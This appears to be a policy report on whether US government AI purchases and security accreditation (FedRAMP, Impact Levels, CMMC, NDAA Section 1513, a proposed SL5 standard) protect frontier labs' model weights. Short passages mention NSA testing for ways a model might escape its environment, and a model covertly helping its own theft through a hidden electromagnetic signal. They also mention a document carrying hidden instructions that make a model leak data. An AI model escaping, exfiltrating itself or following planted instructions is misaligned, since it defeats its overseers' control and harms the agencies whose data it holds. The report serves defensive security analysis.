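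One shared system can also be cheaper than two. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, gives the example of Section 508, a law that required federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into their products than to keep separate federal and commercial versions, so a rule for federal purchases changed what everyone else could buy. The same could happen with security measures that are easy to extend to the whole company, such as hardware login keys or better logs. It is less likely at the top levels of security, because RAND expected the strictest protection of weights to reduce a lab's productivity considerably, whereas making a product accessible does not slow down the vendor's own engineers. A lab would have a strong reason to confine that burden to the few people on government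 projects.

A lab might also value its weights enough to upgrade everything even though it recovers little of the cost. In the example, it would have to value the extra security at more than $98 million, which is not much for a company worth hundreds of billions. But such a lab would probably have bought the upgrade without any repayment, so the $2 million it recovers would add no security.

The government could remove the bias by making protection of the core weights part of what it buys. The lab could then argue that it incurred the whole cost for the contract and bill all of it directly. An auditor might object that commercial customers benefit from the same protection and should bear most of the cost, but the FAR lets the government and the lab settle the treatment of a cost in an advance agreement, before the lab spends the money. Under a prototype agreement they would not need one,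 since they could make the upgrade a milestone and agree on its price.

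## Dollar-a-year deals and what they leave for security

In August and September 2025, the four labs that had just won defense awards also agreed to supply federal agencies for a dollar or less each. The General Services Administration (GSA) arranged these deals through OneGov, a program in which it negotiates directly with a product's maker and offers every agency the same terms. A price that low leaves nothing to pay for the security that federal customers require. The labs presumably expected something else in return, and if that was profitable sales later, the government might still end up paying for security through those sales.

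### What a dollar bought

OpenAI offered the first dollar-a-year deal. On 6 August, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could get a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, for one dollar. The offer covered the entire executive branch workforce, including the Defense Department, "at essentially no cost", according to OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025).

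Anthropic matched the $1 price within a week and extended the offer to Congress and the courts. The deal also included technical help and Claude for Government, a version for sensitive but unclassified work that GSA described as supporting FedRAMP High workloads. Google charged 47 cents for a package that GSA (2025) listed as including security features such as access controls and threat protection. xAI offered its Grok models for 42 cents, with engineers to help agencies install them, and agreed to the longest term.

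The table sets these terms beside the ones in GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list that the agency updated in late November 2026. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.)

| Seller and product | 2025 price per agency | Original term | Terms in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | One year | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic, Claude | $1 | Up to one year | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
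| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 | One year | $0.47 until February 2027 |
| xAI, Grok | $0.42 | 18 months | $0.42 until March 2027 |

The search company Perplexity has a similar deal at 25 cents.

The dollar offers from OpenAI and Anthropic ended in the fall of 2026. Agencies now pay both companies for the tokens they use, with no minimum purchase, and state and local governments can buy on the same terms. OpenAI is also waiving its usual license fee of $15 per user per month (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Google has so far kept its old price, and in November it extended its 47-cent deal for the second time (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

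Accounts of Anthropic's original price differ. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives it as $1 per user, while GSA's 2025 announcement gives it as $1 per agency. An agency with 1,000 users would pay either $1,000 or $1 a year, and neither amount matters to a lab.

### Why the price cannot cover the cost

None of the labs has published what it costs to serve a federal user, but RAND's rate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens allows a rough estimate. At that rate, a dollar pays for at least 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words. In an agency of 1,000 people, that is 150 words each for the year. Even if the true cost were a hundred times lower, the dollar would cover only about 60 words per person per working day. A dollar per user, rather than per agency, might pay for a light user's computing, but not for the engineers who help agencies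 set the product up.

The lab also has costs that, unlike computing, don't grow with use. Before the first federal employee logs in, it needs a system that meets the government's standard. It has to pay for the assessment and then for staff to monitor the system. If 400 agencies sign up at a dollar each, the lab receives $400 for the year to put toward these costs.

Ordinary prices suggest how much the labs gave away. The Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* reports that the government had previously contracted to pay 191 dollars per user per year for ChatGPT. Maginative's *OpenAI Is Offering ChatGPT Enterprise to the Entire Federal Government for $1* puts the usual business price at around 60 dollars per user per month. An agency with 1,000 employees would have paid 191,000 dollars a year at the government price and about 720,000 at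 the business price.

GSA claims that its AI agreements have saved the government about 1.4 billion dollars while giving some 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools, or about 400 dollars per employee. The savings figure overstates what the sellers lost, because few agencies would have bought full-price accounts for everyone, and it includes sellers other than the four labs. But it is about 175 times the 8 million dollars that the Defense Department had obligated to the four labs under the 2025 awards. Even if the real loss were a twentieth of GSA's figure, it would far exceed the amount obligated.

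During the promotional year, then, the companies subsidized security for the government. The labs' investors and private customers paid for the government's monitored service, which was accredited in some versions. OpenAI, at least, did not get training data in exchange, since Maginative reported that the company's safeguards keep agency data out of training.

A sale at a loss can still improve a lab's security. GSA requires sellers of AI cloud services to have FedRAMP authorization or be in the process of getting it, and a lab might add protections to meet that rule. But the lab would pay for them itself, as it would under an ordinary regulation, so the purchase would not be a subsidy.

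### What the sellers get in return

The best reason for a lab to sell at a loss is that a cheap trial leads to paid sales. Laura Stanton, who then ran GSA's contracting arm, gave a similar account from the buyer's side, saying that agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchase and that charging by use was "the next logical step".

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the clearest example so far. It gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, after the dollar offer. Two months later the president ordered every agency to drop Anthropic, but HHS kept a deployment running. On 19 October 2026, with the offer about to end, HHS published its plan to give Anthropic a sole-source contract until it could hold a competition. The department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, although its list of tasks included general ones such as chat,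 drafting and summarizing. In FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman read this as an apparent admission that the department depends on Claude.

This kind of dependence is likely because people who have built their work around one product are reluctant to relearn it on another, and an agency that switches has to redo approvals and connections to its own systems. OpenAI says more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that use of Claude in federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year and that about 500 federal, state and local bodies now use it.

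The new deals could bring in substantial revenue. Anthropic estimates that the 40 percent discount will save the government 1 billion dollars. If that figure is simply the discount on expected use, the same use would cost 2.5 billion at full price, and governments would pay Anthropic 1.5 billion by January 2029. That is about 670 million dollars a year, compared with the 2 million the Defense Department obligated to the company in 2025. Anthropic has not published how it arrived at the estimate, and companies have an incentive to choose a high one. Still, a loss on the dollar year looks like a sensible investment if even a tenth of those sales arrive.

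A cheap offer may also speed up security authorization, which would help the lab win later customers because GSA advises agencies to reuse approvals that other agencies have already given. OpenAI's case fits this explanation: GSA's 2025 announcement of the ChatGPT deal did not mention FedRAMP, while the 2026 renewal includes models in FedRAMP-authorized environments. Google and Anthropic fit it less well, because GSA was already advertising FedRAMP High for Google's cloud products and Claude for Government when it announced their deals, so the deals cannot have caused those authorizations.

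The evidence that government work improves a lab's reputation with private customers is weaker. A bank or hospital might trust a product more if federal agencies use it for sensitive work. Businesses contacted Anthropic in alarm after the Defense Department labeled it a supply chain risk, which suggests that official disapproval worries private customers. But the labs' sales material mostly cites commercial success to attract government customers. Anthropic, for example, presented its 2025 offer as a way for the government to get tools that had already proved their value in the private sector.

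### Whether later sales amount to a delayed subsidy

Later sales count as a delayed subsidy only if they make up the loss on the promotional year and then leave something for security. The OneGov discounts make that harder. Suppose a quantity of tokens has a list price of 100 dollars and costs the lab 40 dollars to serve. A sale to a private customer at list price leaves the lab 60 dollars for everything else, including research, salaries and security. At the OneGov discounts, the same tokens leave Anthropic 20 dollars and OpenAI 10. If serving them cost 60 dollars, Anthropic would break even and OpenAI would lose money on every federal sale.

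Federal agencies therefore contribute less to a lab's general security bill than private customers who use the same amount. Anthropic's estimate implies that governments would supply 670 million dollars a year, about 3.5 percent of the projected yearly revenue of 19 billion reported in early March 2026. If every dollar of income carried an equal share of a 100-million-dollar program to protect the core weights, governments would contribute about 3.5 million. Their real share would be smaller, since discounted sales leave less money for security and Anthropic's revenue has probably grown since March.

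A lab could put more federal income toward security if it could raise its prices once agencies depended on it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation calls underbidding with this aim "buying-in" and directs officials to stop sellers from recovering the loss through later contracts priced by cost analysis. A percentage discount from a public price list involves no such analysis, so the rule would probably not prevent recovery here. Pricing this way would also not show the government how the seller spends the money.

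Procurement lawyers object to this kind of dependence because it weakens the government's position in negotiations. But a delayed subsidy for security would require it, because a customer that can easily leave will not pay extra for a lab's company-wide protection. GSA has been trying to keep agencies able to leave. MeriTalk reported in September 2025 that GSA officials called that year's offers temporary and wanted longer terms to keep vendors from creeping into agencies' systems. The new discounts run for more than two years, and a lab that wanted to raise its federal prices during that time would also have to raise its list prices for private customers.

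Competition also holds prices down. An agency that finds Claude or ChatGPT too expensive can still get Gemini for 47 cents or Grok for 42 cents. A smaller company that needs federal income to pay for its accreditation cannot match these prices. The sellers most likely to survive in this market are those that can pay for security from other income and therefore least need a subsidy.

The new agreements also guarantee the labs no income, because agencies need not buy anything. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) cited analysts who find costs under this kind of pricing hard to predict and warn that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. An agency that overspends may cut its use sharply the next year, so this income is as poor a basis for a long security project as income from the defense awards.

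Faster authorization has the closest connection to security, because the lab has to spend money on protective measures to get it. xAI's deal comes nearest to charging for those measures separately. GSA (2025) described an "upgrade path" from the 42-cent product to subscriptions in line with FedRAMP and the Defense Department's Impact Levels, with more features and higher usage limits. If agencies upgrade at a good price, they will be paying for better security, but only for the version of Grok that they use. xAI could provide that without changing how it guards its core weights.

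### Anthropic's offer to the military

In March 2026 Anthropic offered to supply the military on similar terms while the Defense Department was cutting ties with it. On 4 March the company received a letter from the department confirming that it considered Anthropic a supply chain risk. The next day the chief executive, Amodei (2026), promised in *Where things stand with the Department of War* to challenge the decision in court. He also offered to keep providing Anthropic's models to the department and the national security community "at nominal cost", with continued help from its engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed. He said soldiers and analysts should not lose important tools in the middle of major combat operations.

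The usual commercial reasons don't explain this offer well. The department was moving its work to other suppliers, so Anthropic could not count on paid sales afterward, and the company already had its clearance and its place on classified networks. However, Amodei wrote that talks with the department had been productive, so the company may have hoped to return. It also had a reason to look cooperative, since it was about to ask a judge for help. Whatever its motives, Anthropic was willing to keep serving the department for almost nothing, even though the department's security requirements are among the most expensive to meet.

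The offer is weak evidence about normal times, because it was meant to cover only a transition and Amodei named no price. But if defense income had been paying for much of Anthropic's security, giving up that income while keeping the obligations would have been expensive. The company could evidently afford it, given its revenue from other customers. At a nominal price, Anthropic or the partners that hosted its models, such as Palantir and Amazon, would have had to pay to keep the classified systems monitored and accredited during the transition.

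## What accreditation checks and what it leaves out

The US government has separate accreditation regimes for cloud services, military systems, intelligence systems, secure rooms and contractors' own networks. A lab with defense customers can be subject to all of them, either directly or through a partner that sells its models.

Most of these regimes use the same catalog of safeguards, SP 800-53, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists more than a thousand controls, such as recording every login or screening staff before giving them access, and sorts them into 20 families. The officials who run each regime choose which controls apply and fill in details such as how often someone must check the login records.

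| Regime | What it protects | Who checks | How long the approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | Sensitive unclassified data in a cloud service | A private assessor, then FedRAMP and the agency | No fixed end, but yearly assessments |
| Impact Levels 4, 5 and 6 | Military data in a cloud service, up to Secret | The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) | As DISA decides, with continuous monitoring |
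| Authorization to operate | Data in any military system | A named official, advised by assessors | Usually up to three years |
| Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503 | Data in intelligence agencies' systems, including Top Secret | An official whom the agency head appoints | As that official decides |
| ICD 705 | Rooms for the most sensitive intelligence | An intelligence agency's accrediting official | As long as the room and its use stay the same |
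| CMMC Level 2 | Sensitive unclassified data on a contractor's network | The contractor itself or a private assessor | Three years, with a yearly declaration |

### Cloud services for federal agencies

A cloud service needs FedRAMP's High baseline, which has 410 controls, if losing the secrecy, accuracy or availability of the agency's data could cause severe or catastrophic harm. The baseline doesn't depend on the value of the seller's own software, so a model that cost billions of dollars to train needs only the Low baseline if agencies use it with data whose compromise would do little harm.

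Under the older route, the company writes a plan explaining how it meets each control, then hires an approved private assessor to test everything inside the authorization boundary, which encloses the machines, software and people that make up the service. According to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Releases New Draft Authorization Boundary Guidance*, the assessor also evaluates connections to outside systems and checks that they do not give anyone privileged access to federal information. An agency then reviews the results and accepts the risk, and other agencies can reuse its work.

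FedRAMP is moving to a faster route called 20x, in which companies prove through automated checks that their safeguards work. GSA announced in August 2025 that AI services would get priority on it. New rules for the whole program, issued in 2026, replace the Low, Moderate and High baselines with classes A to D. FedScoop reported that providers will be expected to update their evidence automatically whenever something changes. Mondaq's *Leveling Up* describes a proposal that would give providers in Class D, the equivalent of High, between 15 minutes and an hour to report an incident. The rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, and Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* gives 11 June 2027 as the last day for new applications under the older route.

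Up-to-date evidence is better than a yearly snapshot, for weights as much as for data, but the new rules define what assessors should examine based on the government's information. FedRAMP's draft *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* included only what handles federal information or is likely to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The version in force since June 2026, *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), uses the term "federal customer data". The copy of the model that answers an agency's questions handles such data, so it is included in the assessment, but other copies of the model usually are not.

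### Military cloud services and permission to operate

The Defense Department adds its own requirements to FedRAMP for the cloud services it uses. Impact Level 4 (IL4) covers controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not secret, such as personnel records and some technical drawings. IL5 covers more sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems, and IL6 covers classified information up to Secret, according to *IL5 vs IL6*, a guide from Knox Systems, which sells hosting for accredited software. At IL6 the provider also needs classified hosting, staff with active Secret clearances, and a connection only over isolated classified networks.

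Each level builds on FedRAMP, so a provider with FedRAMP High has already done much of the work for IL4 and IL5. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a draft list of controls for AI developers, describes IL6 as FedRAMP High plus the rules for national security systems, an extra set of controls for classified information, and the department's own additions. If two of these conflict, the one later in that list applies. Moving to IL6 also requires running the service on separate classified infrastructure.

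DISA, which runs the military's networks, reviews the evidence and grants a "provisional authorization" for one level at a time. The DoD Cyber Exchange, the department's public list of these approvals, has separate IL5 and IL6 entries for the legal software company Casepoint.

The authorization is provisional because it covers only the cloud service. A military unit that builds a system on the service still needs its own authorization to operate. Under the department's risk management framework, the unit classifies the system by how much harm a failure would do, then chooses and applies controls from the NIST catalog, which assessors test. A senior official reads the results, along with a list of unsolved problems and the dates for fixing them, and personally accepts or refuses the risk. In September 2025 the department announced a successor framework with more automation and constant monitoring.

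These approvals can take a long time even for ordinary software. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that installing something as simple as Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months". Much of that effort goes into one system's settings, users and connections, and the official learns little from it about how the software's maker protects its own property.

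### Top Secret systems and secure rooms

The published Impact Levels end at 6, and systems that hold Top Secret intelligence come under ICD 503, which the Director of National Intelligence first issued in 2008. It makes the head of each intelligence agency responsible for the risk in the agency's systems and for appointing officials to accept or refuse that risk. These officials use the NIST catalog and follow much the same steps as the Defense Department, and the directive encourages agencies to rely on one another's assessments instead of repeating them. Cloud companies have often completed this process before a lab becomes involved, as Microsoft had for the service that offers OpenAI's models.

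ICD 705 covers the building, not the computers. It sets the rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the closed rooms where people read and discuss the most sensitive intelligence. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for AI data centers that borrows these rules, gives the main ones. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier that keeps conversations in. Any window the safety code requires must stay shut and have shielding. Alarms must cover every entrance, and guards must arrive within 5 minutes if staff leave classified material out, or within 15 if they lock it in approved containers.

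An intelligence agency official inspects a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) and accredits it for a particular use. Model weights stored there would be far harder to steal in person than weights in an ordinary data center. But a lab that builds a SCIF for government work is not required to keep its own models there, and a room designed for a few dozen people with documents cannot house the thousands of chips that train a frontier model.

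### Contractors' own networks

CMMC is the only one of these regimes that applies to the company's own ordinary computers. It protects government information that its staff handle on the company network, such as the test data and briefings that the 2025 agreements allowed the department to give the labs.

Level 1 has 15 basic measures, and contractors check these themselves every year. Level 2 covers CUI and has 110 requirements, all from NIST SP 800-171, which NIST drew from its larger catalog to keep such information confidential outside the government. A contractor that scores at least 88 out of 110 points and has only minor gaps can get conditional approval, then has 180 days to close the gaps. Some contractors may assess themselves at Level 2, while others must hire a private assessor. The department's schedule called for many more outside assessments from November 2026. Level 3 adds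 24 requirements from SP 800-172, a NIST supplement for information that well-funded attackers such as foreign states are likely to target. The department's own assessors check those requirements.

CMMC comes closer than the other regimes to covering the systems where labs keep their weights. If a lab had the whole company assessed at Level 3, the assessors would test the login systems, laptops and monitoring that also protect its models. But the weights are not government information, so the lab can confine both the CUI and the assessment to a small separate network. Like the cost rules, the CMMC clause applies to prototype agreements only if officials write it in.

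### How Claude and ChatGPT reached military users

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public in June 2024. On 23 May 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, announced that this model and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku had FedRAMP High and IL4/5 approval. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025), the approval applied only within Bedrock, the service through which AWS customers use other companies' models, and only in GovCloud, AWS regions built to meet government security requirements. Anthropic published *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) on 11 June, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also dates the authorization to June.

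Approval came 11 months after public release for Sonnet and 14 months after for Haiku. Both were out of date by then, since Anthropic had released its Claude 4 models the day before AWS's announcement. Neither company explained how much of the delay came from the assessment and how much from commercial decisions. By June 2026, AWS was offering the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 in GovCloud (AWS, 2026).

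ChatGPT instead reached the Defense Department through the department's own AI portal, GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom version that would run in authorized government cloud infrastructure and keep the department's data isolated there. In June an OpenAI official expected it to go live in early July, but it went live on 31 August. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reported that Grok joined the portal the same day and that both had cleared IL5.

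Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes some of what happened during those months. A defense official said that CUI cannot go into a commercial model, so the department needed a version in a separate environment. A former official who had worked on such tests called the process "arduous". The team has to find computing power, track users and what each may see, gather the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask it. While DISA builds the environment, the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out.

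That last check is the closest any of these approvals comes to protecting weights, because a model that copied itself out would also copy out its weights. But the official may have meant something else, such as the model sending messages or running programs outside its environment. Either way, NSA was testing the department's system, not OpenAI's data centers. The account comes from one anonymous former official, and no other public description of the tests mentions escape.

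In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to get approval on classified networks, with Palantir hosting the model. A source close to Palantir told *Scientific American* that it is simple to swap one model in that system for another. The replacement still needs security reviews first, but most of the accredited system stays in place. Palantir runs the system, whose approvals cover Palantir's machines and staff much more than Anthropic's.

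### What the host has already answered for

AWS held the May 2025 approval. Its *Accelerating government innovation* called the company the first cloud provider to achieve these authorizations for Claude and Meta's Llama models. Agencies could then build their own applications inside the approved environment and skip much of the security work otherwise required.

A service can inherit controls from the platform beneath it. FedRAMP gives the example of wiping storage devices before disposal. If a software company runs its product on an authorized cloud platform, it doesn't have to explain how the platform's operator wipes disks. It may still have to explain how it wipes the laptops of the engineers who manage the product. An agency that approves the product would look at both.

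With Bedrock, the lab is responsible for very little. AWS is responsible for the buildings, guards, networks and disks, and for the software that runs the model and keeps customers apart. The agency is responsible for its own user accounts, and Anthropic supplies the model. Neither AWS nor Anthropic mentioned any inspection of Anthropic's own systems, and the design of the service gives assessors little reason to inspect them. The same is true of Claude Gov on classified networks. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access to its models after they go into a national security system, so an attacker inside Anthropic's offices could not use that route to reach government data.

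A lab has to account for more of its own security when it runs the government service itself. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that agencies got access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP authorization. OpenAI is the provider of that service, so even if it rents its data centers from an accredited cloud company, it has to show how it screens the staff who run ChatGPT Enterprise, approves changes to the code and responds to a break-in. Many of those people and tools probably also serve commercial customers, so this kind of accreditation is more likely than AWS's to improve the lab's own security practices.

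However, labs can often sell through an accredited host, which is easier, costs less, and reaches customers sooner than getting accredited themselves. In June 2026, AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced FedRAMP High and IL4/5 approval for OpenAI's models in GovCloud. Agencies can now buy them under AWS's accreditation without relying on OpenAI's.

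### Guarding the data or guarding the model

The same approvals cover models whose weights anyone can download. AWS got Llama models approved together with Claude in 2025, and OpenAI's GPT OSS and Nvidia's Nemotron won approval in June 2026. All are now available for FedRAMP High and IL5 work. These models could not pass if the approvals required secret weights. Assessors approve them because copying the weights harms no agency. An agency would be harmed if its prompts, documents or results leaked, if someone tampered with the model's answers, or if the service stopped working.

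Stolen weights can put government data at risk. An attacker with a copy of the model can practice privately until a trick works, such as a document with hidden instructions that make the model reveal what other documents contain, and then use it on the agency's copy. The secrecy of the weights is therefore arguably "likely" to affect federal information under the FedRAMP draft's test, which would mean assessors should examine it. But the approvals for downloadable models show that officials already accept this risk, which they manage by limiting what the model can reach and monitoring its output.

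Government guidance on AI supply chains has a similar focus. The *SAFEAI Full Report* from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, matches threats to AI systems with controls from the NIST catalog. It also raises the concern that most organizations will run models from elsewhere with little or no way of knowing the risks. This is a worry that the model might harm its buyer, like the Defense Department's stated fear of sabotage by Anthropic.

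The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers of unreleased models to protect the weights with NIST's general cybersecurity framework or a rough equivalent, such as SP 800-172 or the high-impact baseline of SP 800-53. SP 800-172 is close to CMMC Level 3, and the high-impact baseline is close to FedRAMP High. The existing government controls would do a lot of good if a lab applied them to the servers that hold its core weights, but accreditation doesn't require this.

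### A standard written for weights

The *SL5 Standard* shows how security requirements change when the goal is to protect the model. It comes from Thiergart's task force, which wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. Like FedRAMP, it builds on SP 800-53, and the full version will start from IL6. The first edition contains 43 controls in 10 of the catalog's families, including one from a companion NIST document on supply chains. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as building secure rooms or redesigning chips, so SL5 differs from accreditation by more than these 43 controls.

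About half of these controls are already in FedRAMP High. Even then, the SL5 version usually asks for more.

| Safeguard | FedRAMP High | SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Staff screening | Checks before access, repeated for some roles | Five levels of sensitivity, with new checks every 13 to 18 months |
| Approved software | Only approved programs may run | Also no live coding on machines with access to weights |
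| Encryption between buildings | Devices that meet the government's test | A stricter grade of the test, and two devices from different makers in a row |
| Stopping information from leaving | Monitoring and regular tests | Also a hardware limit on outgoing data |
| Two people for sensitive actions | Not in the baseline | Required for work on the weights and for entering the secure area |
| AI chips | No specific controls | Chips that prove their identity, encrypt their links and shut out the host computer |
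| Signals leaking from equipment | Not in the baseline | Shielded rooms and server racks |
| Harmful input | Scans for malicious code | Also screens prompts and training data for attacks on the model |

The difference is clearest in the control on stopping information from leaving, whose text is the same in both because it comes from the shared catalog. Under SL5, the lab has to keep the weights on an isolated group of machines and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave it. This works because the weights are far larger than the model's answers. Over an ordinary data-center link of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy a 2-terabyte file in about 27 minutes. At a limit of 200 kilobytes per second, copying it would take about 116 days, even if the thief used the entire connection. The same limit allows about 50,000 tokens of answers per second, at roughly four bytes each.

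The bandwidth limit would do almost nothing to protect an agency's secrets, because a one-megabyte intelligence report would pass through in five seconds. Protecting documents therefore relies on checking what leaves and who sent it, while protecting weights can rely mainly on limiting how much leaves. A lab could fully meet the FedRAMP version of the control and still have a connection fast enough for someone to copy out its best model in half an hour.

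The standard also covers the exposure of weights while chips are using them, which hardly matters for most government software. Weights can stay encrypted on a disk and on the network, but the chips need them unencrypted to do their calculations. The standard therefore requires an AI chip to refuse access even to an administrator with full control of the computer it sits in, run only signed code, and detect tampering. Chip designers have to build these features in before manufacturing starts, so a lab cannot add them later. The standard also accounts for a model that tries to help with its own theft, for example by varying its chips' electromagnetic emissions to send out a hidden signal. The rules for accrediting a cloud service contain nothing comparable, although NSA's test for an escaping model may be a start.

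In other respects, SL5 is modeled on the government's rules. Areas where staff can access SL5-protected information must meet the construction rules for SCIFs, and only people with the highest sensitivity level may enter them unescorted. The proposal is stricter than the intelligence agencies on cabling. The agencies require protected lines for unencrypted traffic leaving a SCIF, while SL5 requires them for all traffic leaving the secure area from the isolated machines, even if encrypted.

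But the proposal's oversight is much weaker. The lab's chief security officer or site manager would certify the rooms, whereas a SCIF needs approval from an intelligence agency official. The standard is also still a plan, unlike accredited systems, which have been through real inspections. It leaves open whether self-certification would provide meaningful assurance. Other open questions include how low to set the data limit, whether suitable chips will be ready in time, and how to detect attacks hidden in training data, which the best current methods can't do well enough.

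Government work could also help a lab's security in ways that have little to do with money. The NSA certifies a class of network encryption devices to a higher standard than SL5 requires, and only the government and its contractors can get them. The SL5 standard suggests that labs might prefer these devices if the government cooperates. Private companies also need a government contract to use the Defense Department's program for trusted chip suppliers, which could protect some components from tampering. The SL5 standard also notes that a company's background checks on its staff cannot go as deep as the government's. A lab with a defense contract is therefore closer to getting protections that it could not buy. The government would still have to agree that the lab may use them for its commercial weights, and none of the accreditation regimes provides for that.

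## Laws and rules that would put weight security into contracts

None of the accreditation regimes requires a lab to protect its own copies of its weights, but Congress has told the Defense Department to write rules that could. It did so in Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the yearly defense policy law, which took effect on 18 December 2025. The law firm Crowell & Moring called the section "an important first" in *CMMC For AI?* (2026).

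### What the department has to write

Section 1513 of the FY2026 NDAA, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI that the department acquires. The department must then amend its procurement rules, or take similar action, to make its contractors follow the framework. As far as possible, the department should build on existing standards, including the NIST publications behind FedRAMP, and add the new requirements to schemes such as CMMC.

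Extending CMMC to AI would take more than a few extra requirements, because a lab can keep its model weights outside the network that CMMC assessors check. The department would have to require contractors to protect the weights themselves. Section 1513 authorizes this, because the framework's definition of covered technology includes model weights.

The Section 1513 framework must address the "unintended exposure or theft" of AI systems or data. Security must match the national security or foreign policy risk if someone stole the technology or tampered with it. FedRAMP baselines instead depend on the harm from losing an agency's data. A foreign military could copy a model and run it for its own purposes without touching an American government document, and officials would still have to consider that kind of risk under the framework.

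Congress also told the department to give priority to the most capable AI systems, the ones most likely to interest attackers. At the strictest level, contractors must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, a legal category that includes classified networks and the systems that control weapons and troops. The military's IL6 cloud services follow the rules for such systems. A lab at about SL3 would need much stronger security to apply similar rules to the servers that hold its core weights.

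The section is weaker on insiders. It requires the framework to cover insider threats, but that item refers to the Defense Department's workforce, not to a lab's own engineers, who can most easily copy a model. The list of topics is not exhaustive, so the department may also address lab engineers, but Congress did not specifically require it to. In August 2026, Anthropic put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its current safeguards, so a contract rule could usefully fill this gap.

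### Whether the rules can reach a lab's own servers

The covered technology is an AI system that the department acquires, together with "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it. The listed components include source code, model weights, training data, details of the methods used and software for testing the system. A covered company has "a contract or other agreement" with the department to develop, deploy, store or host such technology. The words "other agreement" include prototype deals like the 2025 awards, which the CMMC clause doesn't cover unless officials add it to them.

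Together, these definitions cover the developer's own training and storage systems as well as the product it delivers. A lab does not hand over its training data or research methods when it sells a model, so Congress would have had little reason to list them if it meant to protect only the delivered copy. The department must also fit its requirements to the technology that each contractor has "developed, deployed, stored, or hosted", and a lab does most of its developing and storing on machines it owns or rents.

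A lab's lawyers could argue for a narrower reading. The framework's stated purpose is to reduce risks to the department from using AI, and its list of topics refers to the department's own systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) similarly summarizes the section as a way to reduce the risk of using the department's AI. On this reading, the framework would not cover a commercial copy of a model in a lab's data center. The wider reading seems stronger, because the definitions are much more specific than the statement of purpose. But the department will write the rules, and it could choose the narrower reading to avoid a fight with its suppliers.

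Even the wider reading leaves some of a lab's models unprotected.

| What the lab has | Does Section 1513 reach it? |
|---|---|
| The copy installed on the department's networks | Yes |
| The lab's own copy of a model that it sold directly to the department | Probably |
| Unpublished methods behind a model that the department bought | Probably |
| The general model from which the lab made a special military version | Arguably |
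| A model that the department uses only through another company's service | Unclear |
| A new model that the department has not acquired | No |

A military version such as Claude Gov presumably starts from a general model that the lab also sells to businesses. The general model's weights could count as a component involved in developing the military version, in which case the lab would have to protect them too. A lab could argue that the department had acquired only the military version.

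Sales through partners are a bigger problem. When the department buys Claude from Palantir or Amazon, its agreement is with the partner, and it may have none with Anthropic. Section 1513 does not mention subcontractors. The department could require its contractors to pass the rules on to their suppliers, but if it did not, a lab could avoid the rules by selling only through other companies. It is also unclear whether the department "acquires" a model when it only pays per token, since the section does not define the word.

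A foreign state would most like to steal a lab's newest model, which the lab may have had for months before the department buys it. Eleven months passed between the public release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its approval in Amazon's government cloud. During such a gap, Section 1513 would not apply directly to the new model. A lab that keeps old and new models on the same servers would protect both by following the rules for the older one. If it moved the older model elsewhere, the new one would lose that protection.

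### The cost clause and the missing deadline

Before it imposes a requirement, the department must consider the costs and benefits for itself, for national security and for American leadership in technology. In particular, it must weigh any slowdown in AI development against the reduction in security risks. Officials could most easily use this clause to reject measures at SL4 and above, which would help most against foreign states but also slow research most. The clause can also support strict rules, because a rival that stole a leading model would erase part of the lead that Congress wants to keep.

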